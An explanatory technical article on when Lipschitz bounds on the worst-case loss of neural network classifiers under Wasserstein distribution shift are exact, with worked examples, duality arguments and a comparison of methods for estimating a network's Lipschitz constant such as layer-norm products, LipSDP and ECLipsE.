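# How tight are Lipschitz bounds on the worst-case loss of neural network classifiers?

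## What does a Lipschitz bound on worst-case loss say?

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several classes. Engineers judge it by its average loss on a sample of labelled examples. The loss is a number that is small when the network favours the right label strongly and large when it favours a wrong one. Data in use rarely follow the same distribution as the sample, and the average loss can then rise. A Lipschitz bound puts a ceiling on the rise. It multiplies the size of the shift by a single number L, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply the loss can climb as the input moves:

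V(ε) ≤ V(0) + Lε

V(0) is the average loss on the sample. The transport budget ε limits how far the data distribution can shift from the sample, and the worst-case loss V(ε) is the largest average loss over all distributions within that limit. The inequality holds for every valid L, but the right-hand side can be much larger than the left.

Finding V(ε) is a problem in distributionally robust optimisation, which studies how to make decisions that work well when the exact distribution of the data is unknown. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Later researchers instead considered distributions close to the observed sample, with closeness measured, for example, by the Wasserstein distance (defined below). Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015),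 in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, showed that convex optimisation can compute the worst case over a Wasserstein neighbourhood of the sample for many losses. Earlier methods relied on global search, which was not guaranteed to find the optimum.

### Logits and losses

For K classes, the network outputs K numbers, called logits, and predicts the class with the largest logit. For example, suppose a classifier sorts points (x₁, x₂) in the plane into two classes, A and B, and gives A the logit 0 and B the logit 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2. At the input (0, 0), the logits are 0 and −2, so the classifier predicts A.

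A margin is a rival class's logit minus the true class's logit, and the margin loss is the largest margin over all rivals. A positive margin loss means the input is misclassified. If the true label at (0, 0) is A, the margin loss there is −2. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is ln(1 + Σ e^margin), summed over all rivals. With one rival, a margin of −2 gives a cross-entropy of 0.127, and a margin of 5 gives 5.007. The two losses are therefore nearly equal on badly misclassified inputs. As the classifier becomes more confident in the correct label, cross-entropy levels off near zero while the margin loss keeps falling.

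Neither loss is an error rate, but an upper bound on cross-entropy also gives an upper bound on the error rate. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) show in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that every misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, about 0.693. If the worst-case cross-entropy is 0.2, the worst-case error rate is therefore at most 0.2/0.693, or about 29 per cent.

### Norms, dual norms and the Lipschitz constant

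How far an input has moved depends on the norm used to measure it. The displacement (1, −2) has length 3 in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. It has length about 2.24 in the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length, and length 2 in the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute change. Le and colleagues use the ℓ∞ norm in their image experiments, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

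Each norm on displacements comes with a dual norm on slopes. The margin loss in the example has the gradient (3, 4) everywhere. The dual norm of that gradient is the largest rate at which the loss can rise per unit of distance, over all directions:

| Input norm | Dual norm of (3, 4) | A direction of length 1 that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | (0, 1) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | (1, 1) |

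The directions in the last column are dual-norm maximisers, and for ReLU networks much of the question of exactness turns on them.

A number L is a Lipschitz constant of the loss if the loss at any two inputs differs by at most L times the distance between them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) describes the smallest such number as the slope of the steepest line segment between any two points on the function's graph. Under the ℓ2 norm, the margin loss in the example has the constant 5. The cross-entropy has the same constant, although its slope is only 0.60 at (0, 0) and approaches 5 without reaching it as the margin grows.

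The smallest Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to find, so people usually multiply separate bounds for its parts. Le and colleagues use the fact that cross-entropy changes by at most 2^(1/r) times the change in the logits, when inputs are measured in the ℓr norm and logits in the dual norm. They multiply this factor by a Lipschitz constant of the network to get one for the loss. In the example, under the ℓ2 norm, the product is √2 × 5 ≈ 7.07, which is valid but 41 per cent larger than the smallest constant.

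### Distance between distributions

The sample is like a set of equal piles of dirt, one on each example. A transport plan lists how much dirt moves from each pile to each destination, and it may split a pile. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 between two distributions is the smallest total of mass times distance among all plans that turn one into the other.

In classification, an example is an input together with a label. Le and colleagues set the cost of a move to the distance between the two inputs if the label stays the same, and to infinity if it changes, so no label can change under a finite budget. V(ε) therefore covers noisy or altered images, but not wrong labels or changes in the class proportions. If 30 per cent of the sample are cats, then cats make up 30 per cent of every distribution under consideration.

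The Wasserstein distance of order p raises each distance to the power p, averages over the mass and takes the p-th root. The distance of order infinity is the largest distance that any of the mass travels. The Wasserstein ball of order p and radius ε contains every distribution whose order-p Wasserstein distance from the sample is at most ε.

Suppose a sample has 100 examples, and the optimal transport plan under every order moves one of them a distance of 10 and leaves the rest in place. The distance between the original and new distributions is then 0.1 in order 1, 1 in order 2 and 10 in order infinity, so with a radius of 0.1, only the order-1 ball contains the new distribution. In general, the order-1 distance is never larger than a higher-order distance, because an average never exceeds a root mean square or a maximum. The 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues derives this from Jensen's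 inequality. The order-1 ball therefore contains every higher-order ball of the same radius, so its worst-case loss is at least as large, and any upper bound on that loss holds for every order.

An adversary with an order-1 budget can move a small fraction of the mass very far. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with the whole sample at 0 and a loss equal to the square of the input. Moving a fraction ε/ρ of the mass to a distance ρ uses the whole budget ε and adds (ε/ρ) × ρ² = ερ to the average loss. Since ρ can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case loss is infinite for every positive budget. If the loss instead has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning it grows by at most L per unit of distance, the same move adds at most (ε/ρ) × Lρ = Lε, however large ρ is.

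### Deriving the bound

The full argument is hardly longer. Let P be the sample, let Q be any distribution in the order-1 ball, and take the cheapest plan from P to Q. It moves mass from inputs x to inputs x′ with the label y unchanged, and the average distance is at most ε. Then

average loss under Q − average loss under P
= average over the plan of [loss(x′, y) − loss(x, y)]
≤ average over the plan of L‖x′ − x‖
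≤ Lε.

Since this holds for every Q in the ball, it holds for the worst one, and V(ε) ≤ V(0) + Lε follows.

Kuhn and colleagues reach the same result in their tutorial through the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, which states that the order-1 distance between two distributions equals the largest difference between their averages of any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1. The loss divided by L is one such function. They also point out that arguments of this type are central to the stability theory of stochastic programming, which studies how far an optimal value moves when the underlying distribution changes, so the inequality did not originate in robust machine learning.

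The bound is still in routine use. *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (2026), on dispatching electric vehicles, proves it in a few lines as a "standard Lipschitz robustness bound". That paper averages a value that should stay high, so the inequality gives a lower bound on the worst-case average, equal to the ordinary average minus L times the budget.

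### Certificates and regularised training

The bound can serve as a certificate, a ceiling on the loss a user can expect on new data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn attach a confidence level to their certificate. If the ball contains the true distribution with 95 per cent confidence, V(ε) is a ceiling on the true average loss with at least that confidence. V(0) + Lε is then a higher ceiling that requires only a value for L, not a search over distributions.

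This statistical reading is of little use for images. In Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's formula, once the number of examples N is large enough, the radius ε shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/m), where m is the number of coordinates in each example. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the factor for 10,000 examples is 0.997. Even for smaller problems, they find the formula too conservative and advise setting the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping, which reuse the sample. For images, ε is better understood as the size of a shift we want the classifier to withstand.

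The bound also serves as a training objective. Minimising V(0) + Lε instead of V(0) penalises steep losses, and Kuhn and colleagues explain in their tutorial that training against a Wasserstein ball is often equivalent to regularised training, which adds a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty can then be interpreted as the increase in worst-case loss from a shift of size ε, but this interpretation is accurate only if the bound is tight. If the bound is loose, training also penalises steepness that cannot raise the loss under any shift within the budget.

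### Where slack enters

The derivation becomes an inequality when it replaces the actual change in loss with L‖x′ − x‖. This multiplies the full distance by the steepest slope anywhere in input space, whether or not the mass crosses that slope. A network with two ReLU units is enough to show the effect. (A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise.) Let the input be a single number x, the true class have the constant logit 0.5, and the only rival have the logit ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2). The sample is one example at x = 0.

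The margin loss is −0.5 up to x = 1, climbs with slope 1 to 0.5 at x = 2, and stays there. Its smallest Lipschitz constant is 1. The best plan for an order-1 adversary with a budget of up to 2 is to send a fraction ε/2 of the mass to x = 2, where each unit of mass has gained 1 over a distance of 2. The average loss therefore rises by ε/2, half of what the bound allows. The table compares the rise in loss under the bound with the exact rise for three orders:

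| Budget ε | Lipschitz bound | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bound is loose for several reasons. Mass from x = 0 must first cross a flat stretch, which uses budget without raising the loss. The loss stops rising beyond x = 2, so additional budget has no effect there, but the bound keeps growing. At higher orders, the adversary can concentrate the budget on a small part of the mass only less efficiently, or not at all, so a bound derived for order 1 overshoots further. At ε = 1, this bound allows the loss to rise by 1, but an order-infinity adversary cannot raise it at all.

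### An optimal constant is not an exact bound

In this example the smallest valid Lipschitz constant is 1, yet the bound is at least twice the true rise. A constant is optimal if it is the smallest valid one for the function. A bound is exact if it equals V(ε) and loose if it is larger. Authors use "tight" for both optimal constants and exact bounds, which can cause confusion. Optimality depends only on the function, whereas exactness also depends on where the sample lies, the budget and the order of the ball.

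*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) gives the optimal Lipschitz constant for a linear classifier that turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and scales them to sum to 1. When changes in both the inputs and the probabilities are measured in the ℓ2 norm, the optimal constant of the map from inputs to probabilities is D/(2√2), where D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. In the two-class example from the start, the weight vectors are (0, 0) and (3, 4), so D = 5 and the constant is 1.77. With two classes, the probabilities change by equal and opposite amounts, so the optimal constant for the probability of B alone is 1.77/√2 = 1.25.

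Now suppose that probability is the loss for a single example at (0, 0) with the label A. The slope reaches 1.25 only where the two classes tie. It is smaller at the example, which starts short of the tie, and it falls again past the tie. With a small budget, an order-1 adversary does best by moving part of the mass about 0.58 in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which raises the average loss by 1.02 per unit of budget. The constant of 1.25 is optimal, but the bound built on it is more than a fifth too high.

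The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem does not close this gap, even though it is an equality. The theorem concerns the Lipschitz function that best separates two fixed distributions, whereas the worst-case loss concerns the worst distribution for a fixed function. For a given loss, there may be no distribution in the ball whose average loss equals V(0) + Lε, and no sequence of them whose average losses approach it.

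## When does the bound equal the worst-case loss?

With an order-1 budget, whether the bound equals the worst-case loss depends on how steeply the loss rises away from the sample points and how far it keeps rising. The argument works for any loss with a finite Lipschitz constant, not just neural network losses. Let the sample consist of N equally weighted examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and let L be the smallest Lipschitz constant valid for every label in the sample. Any larger constant makes the bound loose at every positive budget.

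### How V(ε) grows with the budget

V never falls as ε grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. V is also concave, meaning that each extra unit of budget adds at most as much loss as the unit before it. To see why, take a worst distribution for budget ε₁ and another for budget ε₂. An adversary can move half of every pile of mass according to the first transport plan and half according to the second. The combined plan costs (ε₁ + ε₂)/2 and yields the mean of the two average losses, so

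V((ε₁ + ε₂)/2) ≥ ½V(ε₁) + ½V(ε₂).

The same argument works for unequal shares, and for distributions that only come close to the worst case.

Plotted against ε, the Lipschitz bound is a straight line. The worst-case loss V starts at the same point and can only bend downwards from that line. If the two are equal at one budget, they are equal at every smaller one, and once they separate, the gap keeps widening. For example, a bound that is exact at ε = 0.1 is also exact at 0.05 but may be loose at 0.2.

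### Strong duality

V(ε) is a maximum over infinitely many distributions. Strong duality turns it into a minimum over a single number λ:

V(ε) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + (1/N) Σᵢ sup over x′ of [loss(x′, yᵢ) − λ‖x′ − xᵢ‖] }

Suppose the adversary may move mass any distance but incurs a penalty of λ per unit of distance. For the example xᵢ, the best they can do is the supremum in the formula, where the penalty is subtracted from the loss at the destination. The term λε adds back the penalty for using the whole budget. An adversary who stays within the original budget never incurs a penalty larger than λε, so the right-hand side is at least V(ε) for every penalty rate λ.

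The two sides are equal at the best multiplier because V is concave. Concavity means that some straight line touches the graph of V at ε and lies on or above it everywhere else. If the multiplier is the slope of that line, no other budget gives a larger value of V minus the penalty, which is the multiplier times the budget. An adversary who is free to choose any budget therefore gains nothing by choosing one other than ε.

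*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) states this duality for continuous losses. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) states it for finite samples, provided the loss grows no faster than the distance raised to some power no greater than the order of the ball. Every Lipschitz loss meets this condition when the order is 1.

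The Lipschitz bound is the formula's value at λ = L, where λ is the penalty per unit of distance moved. At this penalty, no move raises the loss by more than its penalty, so each supremum is the loss at the original example and the total is V(0) + Lε. The bound is exact when no smaller λ gives a smaller total. Lowering λ reduces the λε term, but some moves then raise the loss by more than their penalty, which increases the suprema. The bound is loose if, for some λ < L, the reduction in λε is larger than the increase from the suprema.

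The minimisation is over one number, but each trial value of that number requires a search of the whole input space for every example. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, therefore consider an equality with the Lipschitz form much more desirable, but note that it needs stronger conditions.

### Upper and lower limits on the slope of V

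Two properties of the loss limit how fast V can grow. The data growth slope is the largest ratio of loss gained to distance moved, starting from a sample point and keeping its label. The asymptotic slope is the largest rate at which the loss grows with distance as an input goes to infinity, again over the labels in the sample. Either slope counts as zero if the loss never rises in the relevant sense. For every positive budget,

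asymptotic slope ≤ (V(ε) − V(0))/ε ≤ data growth slope ≤ L.

The middle inequality holds because moving mass away from a sample point increases its loss by at most the data growth slope per unit of distance, and the average distance is at most ε. The last inequality holds because the data growth slope considers only pairs of points that include a sample point, while L covers all pairs.

To prove the first inequality, we take an example whose label has the largest asymptotic slope. We move a fraction ε/D of the total mass from this example to a point at a large distance D, chosen so that the rise in loss per unit of distance is close to that slope. The mass moved times the distance is exactly ε. As D grows, ε/D falls below the example's share of the mass, and the rise in average loss approaches ε times the asymptotic slope.

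For the two-unit ReLU network described earlier, the asymptotic slope is 0, the data growth slope is 1/2 and L is 1.

The average slope of V starts at the data growth slope for very small budgets and falls towards the asymptotic slope for very large ones. When the budget is small, an adversary can use the best available move, or one nearly as good, until all of the example's mass has been moved. For large budgets, consider any λ above the asymptotic slope. Over long distances, λ times the distance grows faster than the loss, so every supremum in the dual formula is finite and V(ε) is at most λε plus a constant. The constant divided by ε tends to zero as ε grows, so the limit of the average slope is at most λ.

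### Exact at every budget

Therefore, on an unbounded input space, the bound is exact for every ε if and only if the asymptotic slope equals L. If they are equal, the chain of inequalities forces V to grow at rate L. If the slope is smaller, V eventually falls below the bound.

The linear classifier from the first section, with the margin 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 and one example at (0, 0), passes this test. Under the ℓ2 norm, its cross-entropy climbs at a rate of only 0.60 at the example, yet the bound with L = 5 is exact even for tiny budgets. With ε = 0.1, the bound permits a rise of 0.5, and the adversary can approach it by moving less mass farther in the direction (0.6, 0.8):

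| Share of mass moved | Distance | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.074 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.292 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.479 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.498 |

No single distribution reaches 0.5. Chu and colleagues point out that a worst-case distribution may not exist, and instead construct distributions that come within any chosen tolerance of the worst case.

An exact bound may thus describe a threat that nobody expects to meet. In the example, almost all of the rise in loss comes from a few inputs extremely far from the data. The bound correctly gives the order-1 worst-case loss on an unbounded space, but that worst case may not be relevant to the application.

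### Exact up to a certain budget

When the asymptotic slope is below L, the bound can still be exact for small budgets. Suppose that moving from a sample point to some other point at distance D > 0 raises the loss by exactly LD. The sample point has mass 1/N, so moving some or all of that mass uses a budget of up to D/N and raises the expected loss by L per unit of budget. The bound is therefore exact for budgets up to at least D/N.

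Several examples may have such partners. For each example, let Dᵢ be the distance to the farthest partner, or zero if there is none. In a closed input space of finite dimension, with an asymptotic slope below L, the bound is exact precisely up to

ε* = (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ.

Moving every example to its farthest partner uses a budget of ε* and raises the loss by L per unit of distance, so the bound equals the worst-case loss at ε*. The two are also equal at smaller budgets, because the worst-case loss is concave in the budget. Beyond ε*, some mass must move in a way that raises the loss by less than L per unit of distance.

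The positive distance matters. Suppose the loss is 1 − e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 and 0 for x < 0, with the whole sample at 0. Then L = 1, and very short moves raise the loss by almost 1 per unit of distance, so the data growth slope is also 1. But no move reaches that rate, so the true rise is 1 − e^(−ε) rather than the bound's ε. It is 0.095 at ε = 0.1 and 0.632 at ε = 1. Equality between the data growth slope and L only ensures that the bound has the right slope at ε = 0.

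Liu and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for exactness in their Lemma 2.3, which correspond closely to the two cases above. The first is that, from some point, the ratio of loss gained to distance tends to L along a sequence of inputs going to infinity, so the asymptotic slope equals L. The second is that, from some point z₀, moves longer than some fixed positive distance gain L per unit of distance, or come arbitrarily close to it, and the data have positive probability in every small neighbourhood of z₀. Their setting is regression, where the response may also move, but the argument is the same when labels stay fixed.

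The lemma states that equality holds for every budget under either condition, which is too strong for the second. The proof moves a fraction of the mass near z₀ to a distant point, choosing the fraction so that the average distance moved equals the budget. The fraction cannot exceed 1, so the budget can be at most the mass near z₀ times the distance to that point. For a finite sample, the second condition therefore guarantees equality only for sufficiently small budgets. For a continuous data distribution, the mass near z₀ shrinks to zero as the neighbourhood shrinks, so the proof covers no fixed positive budget unless the distances grow without limit.

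### One loss, three samples

*Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-dimensional example to show that a Lipschitz bound can be loose. The loss is |x| for |x| ≤ 1 and |x|/2 + 1/2 for |x| > 1, so its Lipschitz constant L is 1 but its asymptotic slope is 1/2.

They put the whole sample at x = 2, where the loss is 1.5. Moving right raises the loss by 1/2 per unit of distance. Moving left first lowers the loss, which only returns to 1.5 at x = −2, 4 units away. The data growth slope is therefore 1/2, equal to the asymptotic slope, and V(ε) = 1.5 + ε/2 for every budget ε. The steep part of the loss doubles the slope of the bound but doesn't affect the worst-case loss.

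If the sample is at x = 0 instead, the steep part begins at the sample. The point x = 1 is a partner at distance 1, so the bound is exact up to ε* = 1. The dual formula confirms this. The adversary's net gain is unbounded for λ < 1/2 and zero for λ ≥ 1. For λ between these values, the adversary does best by moving to x = 1 or x = −1, for a net gain of 1 − λ, so the dual objective is λε + 1 − λ. When ε < 1, the minimum is at λ = 1 and gives V(ε) = ε. When ε > 1, it is at λ = 1/2 and gives V(ε) = ε/2 + 1/2. This sample satisfies the second condition of Liu and colleagues with z₀ = 0, so it is a counterexample to their lemma for every budget above 1.

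If half the sample is at 0 and half at 2, only the half at 0 has partners at slope 1, so ε* = ½ × 1 = 0.5. The table gives the rise in average loss for all three samples:

| Budget ε | Lipschitz bound | Sample at 2 | Sample at 0 | Half at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

### Convex losses

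A convex loss on the whole space always has an asymptotic slope of L. At a point where the dual norm of the gradient is within some small η of L, the loss initially climbs at a rate of at least L − η in the unit direction that maximises the inner product with the gradient. Because the loss is convex, it keeps climbing at least that fast in that direction. Since η can be arbitrarily small, the asymptotic slope is L, and the bound equals the worst-case loss at every budget. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove this equality as Theorem 6.3 of their paper.

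The result covers linear classifiers with any number of classes. Each of their margins is an affine function of the input, and both the margin loss and the cross-entropy are convex functions of the input as a result. If w_k is the weight vector of class k, the worst-case loss is

V(ε) = V(0) + ε × the largest dual norm of w_k − w_y,

where y runs over the labels in the sample and k over their rivals. Penalising this norm during training is therefore the same as training against the order-1 ball.

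The logits of a ReLU network generally bend both upwards and downwards as the input changes, so its loss is not convex in the input. Proving that the bound is exact for a network therefore requires either showing without convexity that the loss reaches slope L at infinity, or finding partners for the sample points.

### Non-convex losses

Gao and colleagues show that the bound can be exact without convexity if the predictor is linear. They consider a loss ℓ(t) of the score t = y·βᵀx, where y is −1 or 1, and require the slope of ℓ to approach its Lipschitz constant at infinity. The worst-case loss is then the average loss plus ε times that constant times the dual norm of β. Their proof penalizes the adversary for each unit of distance it moves a data point. If the penalty per unit is below the Lipschitz constant of the composed loss, the adversary can make the loss minus the total penalty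 arbitrarily large by moving the point far enough, so the best penalty per unit is the Lipschitz constant itself.

As printed, the paper's condition requires the slope to approach the Lipschitz constant both as t → ∞ and t → −∞. The paper's own examples fail this condition. The hinge loss, max(1 − t, 0), for instance, is flat on one side. It is enough for the loss to increase at a rate approaching the constant in one direction, because the adversary can choose where to move the probability mass.

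The truncated pinball loss, one of the applications in Chu and colleagues' paper, is an example. It equals 1 − t for scores t up to 1, then rises at a rate of at most 1 over a limited range, and is constant after that. The rise followed by the flat part makes it non-convex, but the bound is still exact at every budget because the loss keeps rising at its maximum rate however negative the score becomes.

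Chu and colleagues also remove the need for a global Lipschitz constant. Their upper bound uses a constant that limits how fast the loss can change only between a sample point and any other point. For instance, the loss √|x| is infinitely steep at 0 and has no global constant, but starting from a sample point at x = 1, it never changes by more than the distance moved. In Le and colleagues' example with the sample at x = 2, this approach lowers the constant from 1 to 0.75, still above the true slope of 0.5. The gap remains because the constant limits decreases in the loss as well as increases, and the steepest change from x = 2 is a decrease from 1.5 to 0 over a distance of 2. Only increases can help the adversary at order 1, so the data growth slope could replace the constant there.

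Their Theorem 3.2 guarantees that the bound is exact at budget ε if every sample point has partners at least ε away that gain the constant per unit of distance, or arbitrarily close to it. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the adversary can move some examples farther than others within the same budget. The hard sigmoid, another of their applications, is an example. In one dimension it is 0 up to x = −1, rises with slope 1/2 to 1 at x = 1, and stays there. Suppose the sample has one example each at −1, 0 and 1/2. Their farthest partners are all at x = 1, at distances of 2, 1 and 1/2. The theorem gives exactness up to ε = 0.5, the shortest of these distances, but the bound is exact up to their mean, about 1.17. At that budget the adversary has moved every example to x = 1, where the loss can rise no further.

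### Higher orders

Only order 1 allows a little mass to move very far, and the bound is rarely exact at higher orders. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wu, Li and Mao, 2022) studies linear predictors with a convex loss of the score. It proves that, for every order above 1, an equality of the Lipschitz form can hold for all data distributions, budgets and sets of allowed weights only if the loss is a straight line or a multiple of the absolute value |t − m|, up to an added constant. From any starting point, these losses increase at their maximum rate in at least one direction. The hinge loss and binary cross-entropy do not, so for them the bound can be loose at order 2 even though it is exact at order 1.

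Liu and colleagues measure the difference for small budgets and smooth losses under the ℓ∞ norm. At order 2, the initial slope of V is the root mean square of the gradients' dual norms at the data points. For the linear classifier with one example at (0, 0), the initial slope is 0.83 at order 2 and 7 at order 1.

### Bounded inputs

Pixels take values between 0 and 1, so the adversary in the dual formula must stay inside a box. As ε grows, V eventually levels off at the average, over the sample, of the highest loss that each label can have in the box. The Lipschitz bound keeps rising, so no positive L makes it exact for all ε. Liu and colleagues remark that their second condition can still produce equality on a bounded space, but this is true only for small budgets.

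A box can also make the bound loose at small budgets, even for a convex loss. Suppose the earlier linear classifier, with its example at (0, 0), has both coordinates restricted to [0, 1] and distance is measured in the ℓ∞ norm. For the margin loss, L is 7, and the corner (1, 1) is a partner at distance 1. The bound is exact up to ε = 1, where the margin has risen from −2 to 5, and V is constant for larger ε.

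For cross-entropy on the same box, the loss is steepest at the corner (1, 1), which gives L = 6.95. The adversary's best move is again to that corner, but the path there crosses a region near the example where the loss is almost flat. The move raises the loss from 0.127 to 5.007 over a distance of 1, or 4.88 per unit. The bound therefore overstates the increase in loss by 42 per cent at every budget up to 1. On the unbounded plane the bound would be exact, because the adversary could move far enough to make the flat region's effect on the average rate negligible.

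This problem affects every ReLU network that uses cross-entropy on a box, unless the loss is constant. If a sample image had a partner, the loss would have to climb at the constant rate L along the line segment between them. On short enough pieces of that segment, the network is affine, so every margin changes at a constant rate. The cross-entropy, ln(1 + Σ e^margin), then curves upwards, or stays constant if no margin changes. Either way, it does not climb at a constant positive rate, so no image has a partner, ε* is zero, and the bound is loose at every positive budget. The gap may still be small if the loss climbs most steeply where the true class scores far below the top class, because cross-entropy is nearly linear there.

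The margin loss can have partners, but a few are not enough at the budgets researchers use. No two images are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so if a single image in a sample of 10,000 has a partner, that pair guarantees an exact bound up to ε = 0.0001 at most. Le and colleagues use a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, for CIFAR-10. For the bound to be exact at that budget, at least 3.1 per cent of the images would need partners, and more if the partners were closer than the maximum distance of 1. With the same budget, an order-1 adversary can replace 3.1 per cent of the images with any others in the box, as long as the labels stay the same.

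## How much slack is in the network's Lipschitz constant itself?

The conditions for an exact bound assume the smallest Lipschitz constant of the loss, but for a deep network people usually have to use a larger one.

Under the ℓ2 norm, the step from the logits to the loss adds a factor of √2, and the constants in use have a fixed order:

pairwise margin constant ≤ √2 × largest Jacobian norm ≤ √2 × LipSDP bound ≤ √2 × product of layer norms

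The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every logit with respect to every input coordinate. Its norm is the largest change in the logits per unit of distance moved in the input. LipSDP is a bound computed by convex optimisation. The pairwise margin constant is the largest Lipschitz constant of the difference between any two logits. The computation required rises steeply from the layer product to the exact Jacobian norm.

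### The product of layer norms

A feedforward network alternates weight matrices with activation functions such as ReLU. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches the ℓ2 length of a vector, and ReLU never moves two vectors farther apart. The product of all the weight matrices' spectral norms is therefore a Lipschitz constant for the network. Computing it takes a fraction of a second for a small network and remains feasible for very large ones. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes this bound as typically loose.

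Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues (2018) point out in *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* that every composition of two layers can add slack. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, and the ReLU units in between leave the result unchanged.

Otherwise, the product of the norms can exceed the Lipschitz constant, as it does for the two-unit network from earlier, with the rival logit ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2). The first weight matrix is the column (1, 1) and the second is the row (1, −1). Each has norm √2, so the product is 2, but the logit's slope never exceeds 1. The first layer turns a change in x into equal changes in the two units, and the second layer subtracts one from the other.

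The layer product also depends on how the weights are scaled between layers. If the weight and bias going into the first unit are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weight is divided by 10, the network computes the same function, but the two norms become 10.05 and 1.005, and their product rises from 2 to 10.1.

Some training methods penalise an even larger quantity. Cranko and colleagues replace the product of l layer norms with the average of their l-th powers, which gives the spectral penalty other researchers were already using. For two layers with norms 1 and 3, the product is 3 and the average of the squares is 5.

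SeqLip (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) reduces the product by accounting for the alignment between neighbouring layers. Sources disagree about whether it gives a true upper bound. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* lists it among certified bounds, while Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) exclude it from their comparison in *ECLipsE* on the grounds that it is not a true upper bound. A certificate should not rely on SeqLip unless the particular implementation has been checked.

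### Semidefinite-programming bounds

Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP in 2019. It analyzes all the layers together, so it can account for cancellation that the layer product misses. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, presents it as the standard convex relaxation of the problem.

For any two inputs to the network, let Δv be the difference in a ReLU unit's input and Δz the difference in its output. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so Δz lies between 0 and Δv, and Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0. LipSDP multiplies each unit's inequality by a non-negative weight, called a multiplier, and adds them up, so the sum is also non-negative. If L² times the squared distance between the inputs, minus the squared distance between the outputs, is always at least this sum, then L is a Lipschitz constant of the network.

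For the two-unit network, both units receive the same change Δx, and multipliers of 2 prove that L = 1 is valid:

Δx² − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)² = 2Δz₁(Δx − Δz₁) + 2Δz₂(Δx − Δz₂) + (Δx − Δz₁ − Δz₂)²

Every term on the right is at least zero, so the output cannot change by more than the input. LipSDP therefore finds the exact constant here, 1, while the layer product gives 2. Rescaling a unit does not affect the result, because adjusting its multiplier compensates.

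For a larger network, one large matrix built from the weights and the multipliers must have no negative eigenvalues. Finding the multipliers that give the smallest L is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves.

One source of slack is that the matrix contains the weights but not the biases. The function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) has slope 0 between −1 and 1 and slope 1 elsewhere. With different biases, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x + 1) has slope 2 between −1 and 1. The two networks have identical weights, so any valid bound computed from weights alone must be at least 2 for both. LipSDP gives exactly 2, twice the true constant of the first network, whose biases prevent its two units from being active at the same time.

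According to Xu and Sivaranjani, the computation LipSDP needs is proportional to n⁴m⁴ for n hidden layers of m units, so doubling either the depth or the width multiplies it by 16. Fazlyab and colleagues offered a variant that needs less computation, LipSDP-Layer, which uses one multiplier per layer instead of one per unit as in LipSDP-Neuron. Another workaround splits the network into blocks and multiplies the blocks' constants, which brings back some of the slack of the layer product.

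ECLipsE, the method of Xu and Sivaranjani, splits the large matrix condition into an equivalent series of small ones, one per layer. It then chooses the multipliers layer by layer from the input onwards, using the next layer's weights to guide each choice. Choosing them in sequence can miss the best overall combination, so the bound may be slightly larger than LipSDP's. This approach reduces the computation to order nm⁴. ECLipsE-Fast reduces it further, to order nm³, by using a single multiplier per layer and computing it from a formula.

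ECLipsE-Fast also shows why the best LipSDP bound is never larger than the layer product. At each layer, ECLipsE-Fast's running bound is multiplied by at most the spectral norm of the next weight matrix, so its final bound is at most the product. Its multipliers also satisfy the LipSDP condition, so the best LipSDP bound is no larger than the ECLipsE-Fast bound. For the two-unit network, the product is 2, ECLipsE-Fast gives 1.41, and both ECLipsE and LipSDP give 1.

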